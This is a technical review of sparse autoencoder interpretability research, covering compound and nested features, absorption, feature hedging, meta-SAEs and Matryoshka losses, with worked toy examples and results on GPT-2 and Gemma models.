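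The rule can reject compound latents that L0 would always accept. Take two features, A and B, that can occur alone, together or not at all. An SAE can have a latent for each, or it can have three latents that never fire together: "A only", "B only" and "A and B". The three-latent version always has a lower L0. To compare description lengths, Ayonrinde and colleagues add up the entropy of each latent, the average number of bits needed to say whether it is on or off. If A and B are each present on 20% of inputs, the results are:

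| | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B independent (together on 4% of inputs) | 0.40 | 0.36 | 1.44 | 1.51 |
| A and B correlated (together on 16% of inputs) | 0.40 | 0.24 | 1.44 | 1.12 |

Separate latents win when the features are independent, and the compound latent wins when they usually occur together.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the rule on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different widths and sparsities to the same reconstruction error and compared their description lengths. The SAE with the shortest description had latents that looked like pen strokes several digits could share. Latents in sparser SAEs resembled whole digits, and those in denser SAEs resembled small fragments. Strokes are a sensible unit for digits, but the evidence for this is how the latents look on a simple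 dataset.

The same reasoning supports hierarchy. In the earlier absorption example, let the parent be "animal" (on 50% of inputs) and the child "bird" (on 20%). The flat code, with latents for "bird" and "animal other than a bird", had the lower L0, but its description length is 1.60 bits. The hierarchical code, which sends "animal" first and "bird" only if "animal" is on, takes 1.49 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues state that the hierarchical code is always shorter.

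Part of this advantage comes from how they count bits. The flat latents and the hierarchical ones carry the same information, since the values of either pair determine the values of the other. A code that took full account of the fact that the two flat latents never fire together would also need only 1.49 bits. The same is true of the 20 colour and shape latents and the 100 compound ones. When two dictionaries can be converted exactly into each other, description length can separate them only if their decoders take different numbers of bits to describe or the code is restricted. The main restriction here is that people should be able to understand each latent, or each small tree of latents, without reference to the others, which Ayonrinde and colleagues call independent additivity. This is a reasonable requirement for explanations, but a model has no obvious reason to organise its features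 to satisfy it.

### Compound latents in toy models

These comparisons concern the best possible solutions. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) checked what trained SAEs do when the true features are known. They trained a tiny network on four features in two pairs, like two colours and two shapes, with one feature from each pair active on every input. The network had to fit the four features into two dimensions, and it placed the members of each pair in opposite directions. If red points east, blue west, square north and circle south, the compound features lie along the diagonals.

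In the post's first experiment, the two features active on each input always had equal strength. The SAEs mostly learned the diagonals, and only one of five runs found a single true direction. This is weak evidence that the SAEs failed because, by the post's own account, every activation in that dataset lies on a diagonal, so the compounds are arguably the dataset's natural units.

The second experiment let the two strengths vary independently, and the SAEs learned the compounds even more cleanly. The result surprised the researchers, but the L1 penalty can account for it. Encoding an input with strengths a and b takes a total activation of a + b with the true directions and √2 times the larger of a and b with the diagonals. With strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, the averages are 1 and 0.94. The diagonals therefore incur a slightly smaller L1 penalty on average, although both codes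 need two active latents on almost every input.

Anders and colleagues then trained the SAEs with single features on 75% of inputs. By the same arithmetic, the true directions should now have a clear advantage, averaging 0.63 compared with 0.77 for the diagonals. The SAEs found the true directions more often than before, but not reliably at any learning rate or penalty tried. Some of these failures probably came from the training process rather than the objective.

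Anders and colleagues also tried penalising similar decoder directions, an idea later developed for language models in OrtSAE. It didn't help, because the four diagonals have the same angles between them as the four true directions. When the penalty used absolute values, some runs ended with two latents pointing the same way. But four features in two dimensions is an extreme case. They expect SAEs to recover the true features when each set is large, because the data is then spread across n² combinations and each one is rare, but they left this for future work.

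More recent evidence also suggests that trained SAEs can end up far from the best solution. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports 200 fits on synthetic data with nested features. The SAE never recovered the full set of features, and it never merged them. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the typical learned direction had a cosine of only 0.5–0.7 with the closest true feature. A compound of two to four equal parts would have a cosine in the same range. But compounds make a code sparser, and these codes had about ten times as many active latents as the true features required. A latent that matches no atomic feature is therefore not necessarily a compound.

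### Stitching SAEs together

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers have to compare SAEs with one another. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) examines whether some dictionary size yields canonical units, meaning a set of latents that is unique, complete and atomic. The study used eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with dictionary sizes from 768 to 98,304.

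SAE stitching tests whether a smaller SAE is complete by inserting latents from a larger one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent has added information that the smaller SAE lacked, and it is called a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and now counts it twice, so the latent is called a reconstruction latent. Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so a latent counts as novel if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the smaller SAE.

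By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE (43%) were novel compared with the smallest. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of equal size, only 6% were novel, so variation between training runs can't alone explain the 43%. One novel latent fired on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities to it of only about 0.3. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its squared error by almost 10%. Small SAEs therefore leave out some features, as well as describing others too coarsely.

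The reconstruction latents are more relevant to composition. Leask and colleagues linked each one to the similar latents in the smaller SAE, then exchanged whole linked groups. These exchanges almost always lowered L0, as expected if the larger SAE described the same information with fewer active latents. Some groups showed ordinary splitting, where one latent was linked to several more specific ones. In others, one latent in the larger SAE was similar to several in the smaller one, which suggests that it combines them.

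The procedure also worked on two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, but the best threshold there was 0.4. A fixed cosine threshold is also imprecise. "Red square" has a cosine of 0.71 with "red" and with "square", just above the threshold for GPT-2. A compound of three equal parts, such as "large red square", has a cosine of only 0.58 with each part, so that threshold would classify it as novel even if the smaller SAE had latents for all three.

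The 94% overlap between SAEs of equal size does not by itself show that they have found atomic features, because two SAEs can agree on the same compounds if the training objective rewards compounds. EleutherAI, a research group, suggests that agreement between runs may depend on the type of SAE, and interprets the evidence on splitting, absorption and non-atomic latents as a sign that the learned features are somewhat arbitrary. Proofs of uniqueness, such as a theorem by Peng and colleagues, have a similar limit, since the unique solution to a mathematical problem is atomic only if the problem captures what "atomic" means.

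### Taking latents apart with a meta-SAE

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The first was a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 decoder directions. The meta-SAE approximates each direction as a sum of about four meta-latents from a set of 2,304.

A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby decomposed into meta-latents for sports activities, sports leagues, words starting with R, references to Ireland, and activities and actions in general. A latent for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and cities in California.

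These are selected examples, so the researchers also tested a random sample of 1,000 latents. They gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's active meta-latents and asked it which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Reconstruction became only slightly worse when the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with its closest match from such an SAE and retrained the encoder.

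The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. The best four of 2,304 random directions would capture only about 5% of a random vector in 768 dimensions, so the decoder directions clearly share components. But almost half of the variance remains unexplained, so the meta-latents only partly account for an average latent. Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in larger SAEs are often compositions rather than atomic. They advise researchers to choose a dictionary size to suit the task, and note that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

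### Siblings also share a direction

A latent that can be decomposed into others may not be compound, because nested features also share components. Bussmann and colleagues point out that when a latent for punctuation splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, each new latent's decoder direction still contains the punctuation direction.

Suppose an SAE has no general latents for dogs or cats, only these four specific ones:

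corgi = dog + c₁

greyhound = dog + c₂

siamese = cat + c₃

persian = cat + c₄

Suppose all the parts are orthogonal and have length 1. The cosine between corgi and greyhound is then 0.5, the same as between "red square" and "red circle". A small meta-SAE would probably learn "dog" and "cat", because each helps to reconstruct several latents. The corgi latent would then appear to break down into "dog" and a remainder, c₁. But c₁ never occurs without "dog", whereas "square" often occurs without "red". The corgi latent contains its parent, "dog", but it isn't a combination of two features that can each occur alone.

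In this example, the parent directions account for half of each latent's squared length. A dictionary of only nested features could therefore score about 50% from the parents alone, close to the 55% that Leask and colleagues measured. The meta-SAE's size adds to the ambiguity. Each meta-latent is active for about 85 latents on average (49,152 × 4 / 2,304), so the meta-SAE must favour widely shared components and can represent little that is specific to one child. Nested features would therefore leave a large unexplained remainder.

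The named examples seem to mix several kinds of relation. Einstein was a scientist and a famous person, so these two meta-latents resemble parents. Having several parents does not make Einstein a product of them, since Max Planck was also a famous German scientist. The capital E is part of the word's spelling. Rugby does not imply Ireland, and Android does not imply Californian cities, so these are presumably associations that the model learned from text. The meta-SAE finds shared directions but does not identify the relation behind each one.

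A product produces repeated differences between directions, while nesting does not. The difference between "red square" and "red circle" equals the difference between "blue square" and "blue circle", because both are square − circle. In the nested example, corgi − greyhound is c₁ − c₂ and siamese − persian is c₃ − c₄, and these two differences are unrelated. Researchers could look for repeated differences among decoder directions. If the SAE has latents for the supposed parts, they could also check whether each part fires without the other.

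A common measure of composition has the same problem. Bussmann and colleagues take the highest cosine between each latent's decoder direction and any other, and treat a lower average as a sign of less composition. The measure is better described as one of shared direction, because it responds equally to composition and splitting, as the 0.5 for corgi and greyhound shows. It also rises with absorption, since a child latent that has absorbed its parent has a cosine of 0.71 with the parent latent if the child's own part and the absorbed part are of equal length. A low average does not guarantee atomic latents either. In the toy model of Anders and colleagues, the four compound directions are all at right angles or opposite to one another, so they score as well as the true feature directions.

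*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) trains a small meta-SAE alongside the main SAE and penalizes the main SAE when its decoder directions are easy to reconstruct from the meta-latents. On GPT-2 large, this lowered mean |φ| by 7.5% compared with an identical SAE trained alone (φ is conventionally the correlation between two on-off variables). Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary SAE. The penalty applies to any shared direction, so it would discourage latents for "red square" and "red circle", but also corgi and greyhound latents that both contain "dog". That may be desirable, since it could push the SAE to learn "dog" separately, but we could not tell from a fall in decomposability which kind of structure the penalty had removed.

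### Compounds that do not come apart

The inference can also fail the opposite way, because a feature that people would call compound may have its own direction. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys ways a network might represent relations between features. If a network only adds features together, a scene with a red square and a blue circle gives red + square + blue + circle, and so does a scene with a blue square and a red circle. To tell the two scenes apart, the network must also record which colour belongs to which shape.

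One proposal is that the network transforms a feature's vector according to its role. To represent the ordered pair (x, y), it computes x + Ay, where A is a fixed matrix. Each feature v then has two directions, v and Av, and an SAE would probably learn a separate latent for each. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features. Counting latents could therefore overstate the number of concepts, and the two directions might affect the model's output differently.

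Another proposal, the outer product, multiplies every coordinate of x by every coordinate of y and compresses the result to the original number of dimensions. With m basic features, this gives m² directions, one for each ordered pair. Before compression, the products for "red square" and "red circle" are orthogonal if "square" and "circle" are. A meta-SAE would probably find little in common between them, even though both involve red. So a feature that a meta-SAE can't decompose isn't necessarily atomic either.

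Leask and colleagues cite Wattenberg and Viégas's survey for the prediction that the sparsity penalty merges features, but the survey's argument is mainly about the model. If the model has its own direction for "red square", an SAE is correct to learn it. Wattenberg and Viégas point to the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, whose SAE had latents for prepositions in scientific text and for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but none for English prepositions in general. Sparsity could explain this pattern, and so could a model that combines features by multiplication. Wattenberg and Viégas present their arguments as conjecture, and it is unclear how often language models use either mechanism. An SAE may also omit some combinations that the model represents because they are too rare for it to learn.

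### Three standards of atomicity

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for three different properties.

Under the shortest-description standard, a feature is atomic if giving it its own latent shortens the total description of the activations. This can be computed without labels, but the result depends on the code used to write the description and on how often features occur together. For example, "red square" can become atomic because the autoencoder's training text mentions many red squares, even though the model hasn't changed.

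Another test is whether features vary independently in the data. Two features are separate if each can occur without the other, and more clearly separate if knowing one reveals little about the other. This test gives the right answer in the second experiment of Anders and colleagues, where the L1 penalty gave the wrong one. The amounts of east–west and north–south vary independently there, but the amounts along the two diagonals do not, since a point at the end of one diagonal has none of the other. Nested features only half satisfy the test, because "dog" occurs without "corgi" but not the reverse. The result also depends on the dataset. If every red thing in a corpus were square, the data could not show that red and square are separate features.

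The remaining standard is whether the model uses the features separately. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a feature as a unit of data that is useful for later computation, so by this standard "red" and "square" are separate if later layers can use one without the other. Researchers can test this by changing one part of an activation and observing the output. If the effect of "red square" is just the sum of the effects of "red" and "square", the compound feature is unnecessary. An effect beyond that sum would suggest that the combination itself matters. This standard is the closest to the definition of a feature as something the model represents, but it takes the most work to apply, and the answer may differ between layers and tasks.

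The standards can lead to different conclusions about the same latent. The word "short" never varies independently of its first letter, and the sparsity objective favours a single latent for both. But in Chanin and colleagues' spelling test, the model used the first letter as a separate feature.

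## Nested reconstruction losses

A Matryoshka SAE is an ordinary SAE whose latents have a fixed order and whose loss includes several reconstruction errors. The first error is computed using only a short prefix of the latents, later errors use longer prefixes, and the last uses the whole dictionary. The early latents must therefore reconstruct the activation without the more specific latents that follow, which removes much of the training incentive for a parent latent not to fire on inputs that a more specific latent covers.

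The name refers to Russian nesting dolls and comes from Matryoshka representation learning, in which Kusupati and colleagues trained embeddings whose first coordinates are useful without the rest. In December 2024, Noa Nabeshima and Bart Bussmann's group independently applied the idea to SAEs under the same name. They then collaborated on the 2025 paper by Bussmann and colleagues.

### The summed loss

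For a dictionary of m latents, the designer picks a series of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ = m. The first mᵢ latents form a prefix, and each prefix gives its own reconstruction. The loss adds up their squared errors:

L = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖² + α L_aux

where x̂ᵢ is the decoder bias plus the contributions of the first mᵢ latents, and L_aux is the usual auxiliary term. Versions with a sparsity penalty add the penalty for every prefix as well.

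For Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues used prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, while those after the first 30,720 contribute only to the fifth. The encoder runs once per input, and BatchTopK selects the active latents once from the whole dictionary, so the limit on active latents is shared across the prefixes. The program then adds the latents' contributions in order and records the error at the end of each prefix. Computing the five reconstructions made training about 50% slower than for a standard SAE. Once a fixed threshold has replaced BatchTopK, no latent's activity depends on the others, so a researcher can use any of the prefixes as a smaller SAE.

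### A first prefix with one latent

The earlier absorption example shows what the extra terms do. The parent direction a occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with the child's own direction b on 20%. Suppose the SAE has two latents and two prefixes, the first containing one latent and the second containing both. We compare three solutions. One has separate latents for a and b, with a first. The other two have absorption, with either the gappy parent latent or the child latent (a + b) first.

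| | Separate, parent first | Absorption, parent first | Absorption, child first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, first latent only | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Average error, both latents | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L0 in the first prefix | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| L0 in the second prefix | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A standard SAE has only the second and fourth rows in its loss, so absorption always gives it a lower loss. The first row reverses this. When the parent latent does not fire on a + b, the first prefix misses the whole vector, with a squared error of 2. When it fires, the prefix misses only b, with an error of 1. A gap in the parent latent now increases the first prefix's error, because that prefix contains no child latent that could reconstruct a instead.

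A Matryoshka loss favors separate latents over absorption only if absorption increases the reconstruction error by more than it reduces the sparsity penalty. With a penalty of λ per active latent in each prefix, the total losses are 0.2 + 1.2λ for the separate solution, 0.4 + 0.8λ for absorption with the parent first and 0.3 + 0.7λ for absorption with the child first. The separate solution has the lowest total only if λ is below 0.2. A Matryoshka loss therefore discourages absorption, but a large enough sparsity penalty can bring it back.

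The protection also requires a prefix boundary between the parent and child latents. If both lie within the first 2,048, every prefix includes both, and the incentive to absorb is unchanged. One remedy is to sample the prefix sizes at random during training, so that a boundary sometimes falls between any two latents. Nabeshima's version samples ten prefixes for each batch from a truncated Pareto distribution, which favours short ones, and always includes the full dictionary so that the last latents get enough training.

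Bussmann and colleagues compared random and fixed prefixes on SAEs with about 16,000 latents. Random prefixes did about as well as fixed ones on most measures and slightly worse on two. Random sizes also complicate training across several GPUs, so they chose fixed prefixes for their main experiments. The number of prefixes mattered more. With three instead of five, the SAE preserved the language model's predictions better but showed more absorption. With ten, absorption fell slightly further, but the model's predictions and the interpretability scores both got significantly worse.

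### Known features and children's stories

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka SAE on artificial data whose true features were known. They arranged 20 features in a tree, gave each its own direction in a 20-dimensional space, and let a feature occur only when its parent did. They then trained a standard SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with 20 latents. In the standard SAE, parent latents switched off when one of their children was present. In the Matryoshka SAE, they stayed on, and each decoder direction closely matched one true feature. The decoder directions still contained small components of other features, for a systematic reason.

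A second experiment used a four-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The researchers trained standard SAEs with between 30 and 10,000 latents and followed individual concepts from one size to the next. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as "Lily" and "Sue". The closest latent in the SAE with 1,000 latents looked nearly the same but often didn't fire on "Lily" and "Sue", which had latents of their own. Someone who saw only the larger SAE could conclude that the model doesn't treat Lily as a female name.

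In a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents, a latent for female words had none of these holes, and Lily and Sue also had their own latents. This example was hand-picked, but the dictionary was 25 times as large as the one where the holes appeared, so it had far more room for latents devoted to single names.

### Results on Gemma-2-2B

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, 500 million tokens of training text and L0 values from 20 to 320. Bussmann and colleagues compared their SAEs with six other types, all trained on the same data in the same order. At an L0 of 40 and a dictionary size of 65,536, the results were:

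| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The drop of two percentage points in variance explained is expected, since absorption uses a limited number of active latents efficiently. The effect on the language model's behaviour was even smaller. When the researchers replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as the alternatives at the higher L0 values. They take this as a sign that the latents capture more of what the model uses.

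Three further tests measured whether latents correspond to usable concepts. In sparse probing, a classifier uses one latent to predict something like a person's profession or the language of a text. Across 35 such tasks, the Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK at every sparsity level and all the other types at low L0. The other two tests erase concepts by switching off latents. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on data in which, for instance, profession and gender always coincide, then switches off the latents for gender and measures how well the classifier predicts profession. Targeted probe perturbation switches off the latents for one class and checks whether only the classifier for that class gets worse. The Matryoshka SAEs outperformed all six alternatives on both of these tests.

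SAEs trained with nested reconstruction losses kept or improved their scores on almost every measure as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while other types often got worse. A meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the decoder directions of one such SAE, compared with 55% for those of a BatchTopK SAE of the same size. The nested SAE's latents therefore share fewer directions, though this measure doesn't distinguish between kinds of sharing. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, its latents were about as easy to interpret as those of BatchTopK.

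The results were less favourable on models that play chess and Othello, where the true features are known and researchers can check the latents against the actual board. Matryoshka SAEs did no better than the other types at an L0 of up to 150, and somewhat worse above that. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that values above 150 are too high for a chess model whose activations have only 512 dimensions. Another reason may be that the board features, such as a given piece on a given square, are mostly not nested. Toy data is still the only setting where anyone has confirmed that the method recovers a known hierarchy, and the method's designers built that data to produce absorption.

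### A child learned before its parent

The argument for the Matryoshka loss depends on the parent getting a place in an early prefix. But the loss gives the early places to the features that reduce the squared error most, which aren't necessarily the most general ones, because the reduction depends on how strongly a feature is active as well as how often. An early objection to the method was that a rare but strongly active child could therefore come before its parent.

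Suppose the child's own part in the example has strength 3 instead of 1, so that 30% of inputs are a and 20% are a + 3b. If the first latent represents the parent, the average error is now 1.8, because the reconstruction misses 3b, which has a squared length of 9, on 20% of inputs. If the first latent represents the child's own part, the error is 0.5, and if it represents the two together, a + 3b, the error is only 0.3. In that last case, the second latent can represent a on the inputs where the child is absent, which makes the full reconstruction perfect. This is absorption again, and here it also gives the lowest reconstruction errors.

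It is unclear how often language models have features like this. The low absorption rate in the first-letter task suggests that they are not a large problem there, where thousands of words share a first letter and no single word contributes much. They could matter more for a parent feature with one dominant child.

### Feature hedging

A more general problem affects the latents that do end up in the first prefix. The method relies on a small SAE learning clean versions of general features, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso) shows that it usually doesn't. An SAE with too few latents can lower its error by mixing some of the features it has no room for into the latents it has, if these features are correlated.

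Suppose the SAE in the original example has only one latent. If its decoder direction is exactly a, the error on a + b is 1. Tilting the direction towards b increases the error on a slightly but reduces the error on a + b much more. The best direction is (2a + b)/√5.

| Input | Reconstruction with a | Squared error | Reconstruction with (2a + b)/√5 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (30%) | a | 0 | 0.8a + 0.4b | 0.2 |
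| a + b (20%) | a | 1 | 1.2a + 0.6b | 0.2 |
| Average | | 0.2 | | 0.1 |

The mixed latent halves the error, even though it represents neither feature correctly. In general, if θ is the angle between the best direction and a, then

tan 2θ = 2 p_both / p_alone

where p_both is the share of inputs with parent and child, and p_alone the share with the parent only. The tilt is small for a rare child. One that accompanies 1% of the parent's occurrences contributes about 1% as much to the direction as the parent does.

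The formula agrees with an experiment in *Feature Hedging*. The parent occurred on 25% of inputs, and the child on 20% of those. The formula predicts that the child's share of the latent's direction is 0.24 times the parent's, and in the trained SAE it was about a quarter. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help prevent this mixing, because the child only occurs with its parent, so including it never makes the latent fire on additional inputs.

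An SAE can also mix features that aren't nested. When two features were negatively correlated, the latent for one took on a negative component of the other, and again the penalty made no difference. When the features were positively correlated but could each occur alone, the SAE mixed them under a weak penalty but not under a strong one. When they were independent, the latent represented only one feature, although the decoder bias picked up some of the feature that had no latent.

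Hedging is in several ways the opposite of absorption. It is caused by reconstruction error rather than sparsity pressure, and it gets worse as the dictionary shrinks. It also adds a positive component of the child feature to both the encoder and the decoder of the parent latent, whereas absorption adds a negative component to the encoder only. Making an SAE smaller to avoid absorption therefore makes hedging worse.

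To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continued training it, along with a copy that had no new latents. If an old latent had been representing a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should change along the new one's. The hedging degree is the average size of this change, minus the same average for 64 random directions. Among SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B, it was far higher in those with 4,096 or fewer, and it did not reach zero in any. In one case the researchers added a single latent, which came to fire on CSS scripts in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction was one for the HTML attribute "rel", which pages use mainly to link such scripts.

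### Why the inner levels hedge

The first prefix of a Matryoshka SAE is in effect a small SAE. In the Gemma-2-2B experiments it had 2,048 latents, well within the range where hedging was strong. Later prefixes also influence these latents but don't necessarily correct them. In the two-latent example, the first latent can stay at (2a + b)/√5 while the second fires only on a + b, where it makes the reconstruction exact. The second prefix then has an average error of 0.06, all of it on inputs with the parent alone. The two prefixes' errors add up to 0.16, compared with 0.20 for the correct solution at the same L0, so even the full Matryoshka loss is lower for a mixture than for the true features.

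The repair also distorts the child latent, whose decoder direction becomes (2b − a)/√5 instead of b. Both effects would leave small unwanted components in the decoder, like those in the toy model with 20 features. The theoretical argument in *HiPACE* has the same gap, because it needs an extra assumption to conclude that a first level with one latent aligns with the parent.

An absorption score doesn't detect this hedging. On a + b, the hedged latent contributes 1.2 of the parent's direction where the activation contains 1, so none of that direction is missing and the SAEBench score is zero. An absorption rate of 0.05 is therefore good evidence that parent latents fire when they should, but it doesn't establish that they represent only the parent. Hedging may be a better error than absorption for a detector, since the latent keeps its recall, but it may not be for steering, because adding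 the latent's direction to an activation also adds a little of the parent's most common children.

### Reweighting the levels

Hedging and absorption push the parent's encoder in opposite directions, so Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso propose making them cancel out. Their balance Matryoshka SAE multiplies the loss of each prefix by a coefficient β. It is an ordinary Matryoshka SAE when all coefficients are 1 and a standard SAE when the inner ones are 0, so lowering the inner coefficients reduces hedging and increases absorption.

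The first experiment used a parent feature with three children, each present on 15% of the parent's occurrences. The SAE had four latents and an inner prefix of one latent. Training started from the correct solution, which made it easy to compare how the solution drifted under different losses. With no inner loss, the parent latent showed absorption. When only the inner loss trained it, it showed hedging. At β = 0.25, the two effects nearly cancelled, and the solution stayed almost correct.

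A single coefficient cannot do this for every child. When the children appeared in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's occurrences, the best value was about 0.17. Even then, the parent latent contained a little of the most common child and had a slight gap for the rarest. A real feature has many children with very different frequencies, so *Feature Hedging* suggests learning a separate coefficient for each latent, but leaves this to future work.

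On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers used five prefixes from 128 to 32,768 latents and set each prefix's loss coefficient to a fixed multiple of the next larger prefix's, training ten SAEs for each multiplier. At a multiplier of about 0.75, which gives the innermost prefix a weight of 0.32, the SAEs did better than both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs at sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation. They also split features less, and absorption remained low. But spurious correlation removal improved as the multiplier rose. The researchers can't fully explain why its results differ from those of targeted probe perturbation, since both erasure tests are meant to measure the same thing.

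Bussmann and colleagues had also tried lower inner weights, with a rule that weighted each prefix by the number of latents it adds. Reconstruction improved, but absorption and spurious correlation removal got worse, and they decided against the rule. The two findings may differ because this rule reduced the inner weights much further. For the five prefixes of the main experiments, it would give the first only 1/17 of the weight of the last, far below 0.32, so it probably came close to a standard SAE. Both papers also found that spurious correlation removal works better with heavy inner weights. It is still uncertain whether a moderate reduction helps in general, because the evidence comes from one layer of one model.

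Another of their experiments fits the hedging account. They stopped the losses of larger prefixes from influencing the latents of smaller ones, so each group trained independently of later groups. At low L0 this reduced absorption even further, but it worsened sparse probing, spurious correlation removal and the language model's predictions. One would expect more hedging if the first group trains purely as a small SAE.

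### Nesting by the number of active latents

*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) uses the same name for a different method. It studies CLIP, a model that represents images and texts in a shared space. The method's loss also sums several reconstruction errors, but every level can use the whole dictionary, and the number of latents that may fire doubles from one level to the next. The first level reconstructs the input from its strongest few latents, and later levels add weaker ones. A uniform version weights all levels equally, and a reverse-weighted version puts more weight on levels with fewer active latents.

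On ImageNet, the reverse-weighted SAE left 0.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 1.1% for a TopK SAE with 256 active latents. But 17% of its latents fired on an average image, compared with 10% for the TopK SAE. The dictionary was eight times as large as the embedding, so 17% amounts to about 1.4 active latents per embedding dimension, and SAEs for language models are far sparser. Zaigrajew and colleagues also identified more than 120 concepts in CLIP and used them to search for images and to examine gender bias in a classifier.

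They describe the levels as running from coarse concepts to fine ones, but there is reason to doubt this, at least for nested features. A latent has no fixed level in their method, because its rank depends on how strongly it fires on a particular input. If only one latent may fire on a + b, a latent for the combination leaves no error, whereas a latent for the parent leaves an error of 1. The sparsest levels therefore reward the same merging that nested prefixes were meant to prevent. The absorption results from Gemma-2-2B do not carry over to this version.

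### Later use

Nested prefixes have since become a common choice. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with dictionaries of up to a million latents. The team used a version of the Matryoshka loss because earlier work had found that it reduces absorption (*Announcing Gemma Scope 2*). They also added a penalty on latents that fire very often. This penalty may conflict with the Matryoshka loss for the most general features, which should be in the first prefix but are active on a large share of tokens.

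McDougall and colleagues used the ordering when training models that read several layers at once. These models take a lot of compute to train, so the team started them from the most useful latents of the single-layer SAEs, which were already grouped in the prefixes. Simply joining the prefixes produced many near-duplicates, since neighbouring layers represent much the same concepts. The team therefore went through the layers in order and, after choosing a latent, excluded the most similar latents in later layers.

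Other groups have used the loss outside language models. *Mind the Tail* (2026) uses ten prefixes in SAEs for the image model DINOv3, and *CFM* (2026) trains a Matryoshka SAE on CLIP's representations of image patches. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) applies the method to embeddings learned from what users click on or buy. It cites the language-model results as its reason, but a benefit measured on the spelling of English words may not extend to these embeddings.

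### Distilling a stable core

Two SAEs trained on the same data can learn different latents, and nested prefixes don't prevent this. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2025) try to find a small set of general latents that stays useful across training runs. They start from a public Matryoshka SAE for Gemma-2-2B and repeat the following cycle.

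1. Score each latent in the first prefix by its effect on the model's next-token loss. The score multiplies the latent's activation by the slope of the loss along its decoder direction, which approximates the effect of changing it slightly.
2. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score. This set is the core.
3. Copy the encoder directions of the core into a new SAE and freeze them. Everything else, including the whole decoder, starts from scratch.
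4. Train the new SAE with the core included in every prefix and exempt from the limit on active latents.

After seven cycles of 500 million tokens each, 197 latents belonged to both of the last two cores. Martin-Linares and Ling then trained new SAEs around these 197 at several levels of sparsity. The new SAEs matched or beat ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several SAEBench measures, most clearly on absorption and on RAVEL, which tests whether one attribute of an entity can change without affecting the others. Interpretability scores dropped sharply at the lowest L0 values. The core didn't count towards the limit on active latents, so the new SAEs had more active latents than the ordinary ones, but a second set of runs with a common limit showed similar trends.

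The evidence that the core is stable is weaker than it may seem. Each cycle froze the encoder directions from the previous core, so a latent that appears in both cores was reselected rather than independently rediscovered. As a control, the researchers trained an SAE around 197 random directions, and it soon stopped using them. This shows that the distilled directions are better than random ones, as one would expect of almost any trained latents. A substantial share of the core carried over from cycle to cycle only when the limit on active latents was 160 or 320, both above the L0 range of 50 to 150 that Karvonen and colleagues recommend for interpretability.

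### Levels without parents

A trained Matryoshka SAE assigns every latent to a level, but it doesn't connect latents across levels. Swapping two latents within the same group leaves the loss unchanged, so with five fixed prefixes the ordering only gives each latent a level from 1 to 5. A latent in the third group could be a child of any of the 6,144 latents before it, or of several, or of none. The loss also doesn't require a specific latent to fire only when a more general one does.

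A late latent is not necessarily specific, either. Rare features contribute little to the total error, so they tend to end up late even if they are quite general, while a narrow feature can come early if it is frequent or strong. In one SAE with 36,864 latents and an L0 of 32, Bussmann and colleagues found that the first 2,304 latents accounted for 22 of the 32 active on an average token, and the last 18,432 for about 3. Latents in the first group therefore fired, on average, nearly 60 times as often as those in the last, and many of the rare ones may have no parent in the dictionary.

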